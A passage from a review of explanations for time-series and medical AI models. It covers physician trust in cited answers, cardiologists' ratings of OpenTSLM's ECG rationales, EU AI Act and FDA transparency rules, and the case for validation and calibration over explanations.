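
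| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

The second row is worrying because physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. But Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing citations at random. A physician who was already drawn to CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously, and some questions may have been harder. Showing the same wrong answer to some physicians with a convincing citation and to others without one would reveal whether the citation changed their answers.

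A fluent explanation for a wrong ECG diagnosis could have a similar effect. The reader might also give weight to evidence the model did not use, since the models in TimeLitmus often cited a traffic or price record without responding to it correctly.

For energy load and finance, the available tests did not measure decisions. The 24 people who tried ProtoTS were asked for facts such as the season, not how much power to buy. In *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, freight analysts compared explanations by OpenAI's o3 model with ones by human analysts and had no clear preference. For share-index forecasts, a language-model judge rated o3's explanations more persuasive than the analysts' in half the comparisons and equally persuasive in the rest. That test included only five explanations by o3, and a trader persuaded by one could still lose money if the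 forecast was wrong.

### The cardiologists' review of OpenTSLM

*OpenTSLM* (2025) presents language models that take medical time series as input and write a rationale followed by an answer. Five cardiologists reviewed 84 rationales, two for each of 42 question templates, from the version that did best on ECG questions. At least two cardiologists reviewed each one.

| What the cardiologists judged | Positive ratings |
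|---|---|
| Whether the model identified the relevant ECG features | 65.5% |
| Whether it connected them properly to its answer | 62.5% |
| Whether it took account of the patient's background and the recording conditions | 85.1% |

The paper's main result is that 92.9% of interpretations were correct or partly correct. The individual ratings show how much of this figure comes from partly correct interpretations. The highest rating is also the easiest to get, because the prompt includes the patient's age and the recording conditions as text, and the model can repeat them without using the ECG.

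The same model answered only 46.25% of all test questions correctly. Unless the 84 cases were unusually easy, the model must often have given partly sound interpretations with wrong answers.

The cardiologists compared *OpenTSLM*'s rationales with the ECG and with their medical knowledge, which measures whether a rationale is correct and plausible. To judge faithfulness, they would also have needed evidence of what drove the model's answer, which the review did not provide. *OpenTSLM* nevertheless calls the rationales "a transparent window into the model's reasoning". Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasoning-Centric Time-Series Analysis*, likewise write that such explicit reasoning improves transparency where predictions affect patient care.

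In one of the paper's own examples, the model is asked whether the P wave, the small wave before each heartbeat's main spike, has a normal duration. In its rationale, the model concludes that the duration "falls within the normal range". It then answers "none", although "within the normal range" was one of the options. The dataset counts "none" as correct, but the model did not reach that answer from the conclusion of its rationale.

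The training data may have encouraged this. GPT-4o wrote the training rationales from plots of the ECGs after the researchers gave it the correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that it performed poorly on such plots without the answers. Like the plans used to train STRIDE, these rationales justify an outcome the writer already knew. The researchers also instructed GPT-4o never to express uncertainty, so a doctor reading the trained model's text may be unable to tell a firm diagnosis from a guess.

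The rationale comes before the answer, so it can influence the answer. Researchers could measure how much by changing "normal" to "prolonged" in the rationale and letting the model finish.

Other expert reviews have the same limit. In *ECG-R1* (2026), four cardiologists rated that model's interpretations more medically accurate on average than a rival's (4.34 against 3.89). Fewer medical errors are a benefit, but they don't show how the model reached its diagnosis. An interview in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* suggests that experts may instead favor explanations that match their own judgment. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one method of explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". Someone who judges this way will give a low rating to a faithful explanation of a model's mistake.

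### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two main provisions on explanation. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, describe what information the system can provide to help explain its output. Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

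The Act originally applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses, such as credit scoring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2027 to regulated products, such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, Article 13 does not yet apply to either group in December 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which has a general start date of 2 August 2026. It is debatable whether anyone can use it before the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect.

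Article 86 also leaves out some forecasters, because it applies only to the listed uses and excludes critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. If a medical device misread a patient's ECG, the patient would have no right to an explanation under Article 86 unless the device also served a listed use, such as triage.

EU data protection law separately gives people a right to an explanation when a decision about them is fully automated. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a credit check that the person must receive an intelligible account of the procedure actually applied, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. The court suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. Such an explanation resembles the faithfulness tests that change one input and observe the model's answer.

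In the United States, the main guidance for medical software is the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which the agency revised in January 2026. It explains when software falls outside the rules for medical devices. Among other conditions, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, and it must not analyze a signal such as an ECG. A heart-signal classifier therefore remains a medical device no matter how good its explanations are. In 2024, the agency and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles that recommend telling users about a device's performance, its limitations and, where available, the logic behind its output.

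None of these texts names prototypes, gradients or distillation, and none of the three would be enough alone:

- **Prototypes** could supply the main elements of a decision if the model decides by similarity. In TimeXL they would leave out GPT-4o's share. People without training may also struggle with them. Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*, cite a test in which non-experts could not make good use of a tool for exploring a time series classifier.
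- **Gradient heat maps** could help a trained user interpret an output, as Article 13 requires. They are unlikely to be clear to a patient or a loan applicant, since even clinicians can find them hard to interpret and act on, according to *UniCoMTE* (2025).
- **A student's written reasons** would be the easiest to read. If they are unfaithful, though, they would give the person a false account of the decision.

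Article 86 also covers the system's role in the whole procedure. For example, a hospital would have to say whether a nurse could overrule the triage score, which no analysis of the model can reveal.

### The case for validation instead

A hospital needs to know how often a model is wrong, for which patients, and whether this is changing. Validation measures this directly by testing the model on new cases, preferably from elsewhere. When Barnett and colleagues tested their brain-signal model at a second hospital, its average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.91 at the first. Showing a prototype beside each prediction would not have revealed this drop, because the model can display a prototype whether it is right or wrong.

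Calibrated uncertainty helps with individual cases. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the ECGs to which it assigns an 80% probability of disease come from patients with the disease. The hospital can send the uncertain cases to a cardiologist. Monitoring continues the checks after the model is in use. Monitoring is easy for load forecasts, because the true load is known a day later, and harder for diagnoses that only a scan can confirm.

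Explanations may also do harm. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a review, warns that an appealing heat map can lead clinicians to accept a wrong classification, and that slight noise can shift the map without changing the prediction. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* describes studies in which explanations increased trust but could also lead clinicians to trust the AI too much or too little. If explanations don't improve decisions and sometimes create false confidence, a hospital would do better to spend its effort on validation.

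The main reply is that average accuracy hides errors. Suppose a classifier reads 900 ECGs from one recorder with 98% accuracy and 100 from another with 68%. Its overall accuracy of 95% looks safe. Heat maps could expose the fault if they highlight electrical noise instead of heartbeats in the second recorder's ECGs. Barnett and colleagues make this argument, warning that black-box models can fail unnoticed by relying on medically irrelevant features.

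Validation can also find such faults if someone tests the right group separately. Sivaraman and colleagues compared their AI's recommendations with the original treatment of 6,928 sepsis patients. The AI did better overall but significantly worse in complex cases, which they discovered by analyzing those cases separately, without an explanation. Explanations are more useful when nobody has thought of the group in advance, as when integrated gradients revealed that a question classifier was relying on the name "charles". But explanations can also miss faults, as when prototypes did not reveal that a bird classifier had learned to use traces of image compression. An odd explanation is therefore a good reason for further testing, which is still needed when the explanation seems sensible.

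This reply is stronger for developers than for doctors. A developer can compare hundreds of explanations, look for a pattern and then check it on separate data, or edit the model as the ProtoTS researchers did. The experiments in intensive care tested only the doctor's situation, with one patient and a few minutes to decide. Researchers could test the developer's situation by planting faults in several forecasting models and measuring whether teams with explanations find the faults sooner than teams with only accuracy figures for each group of patients.
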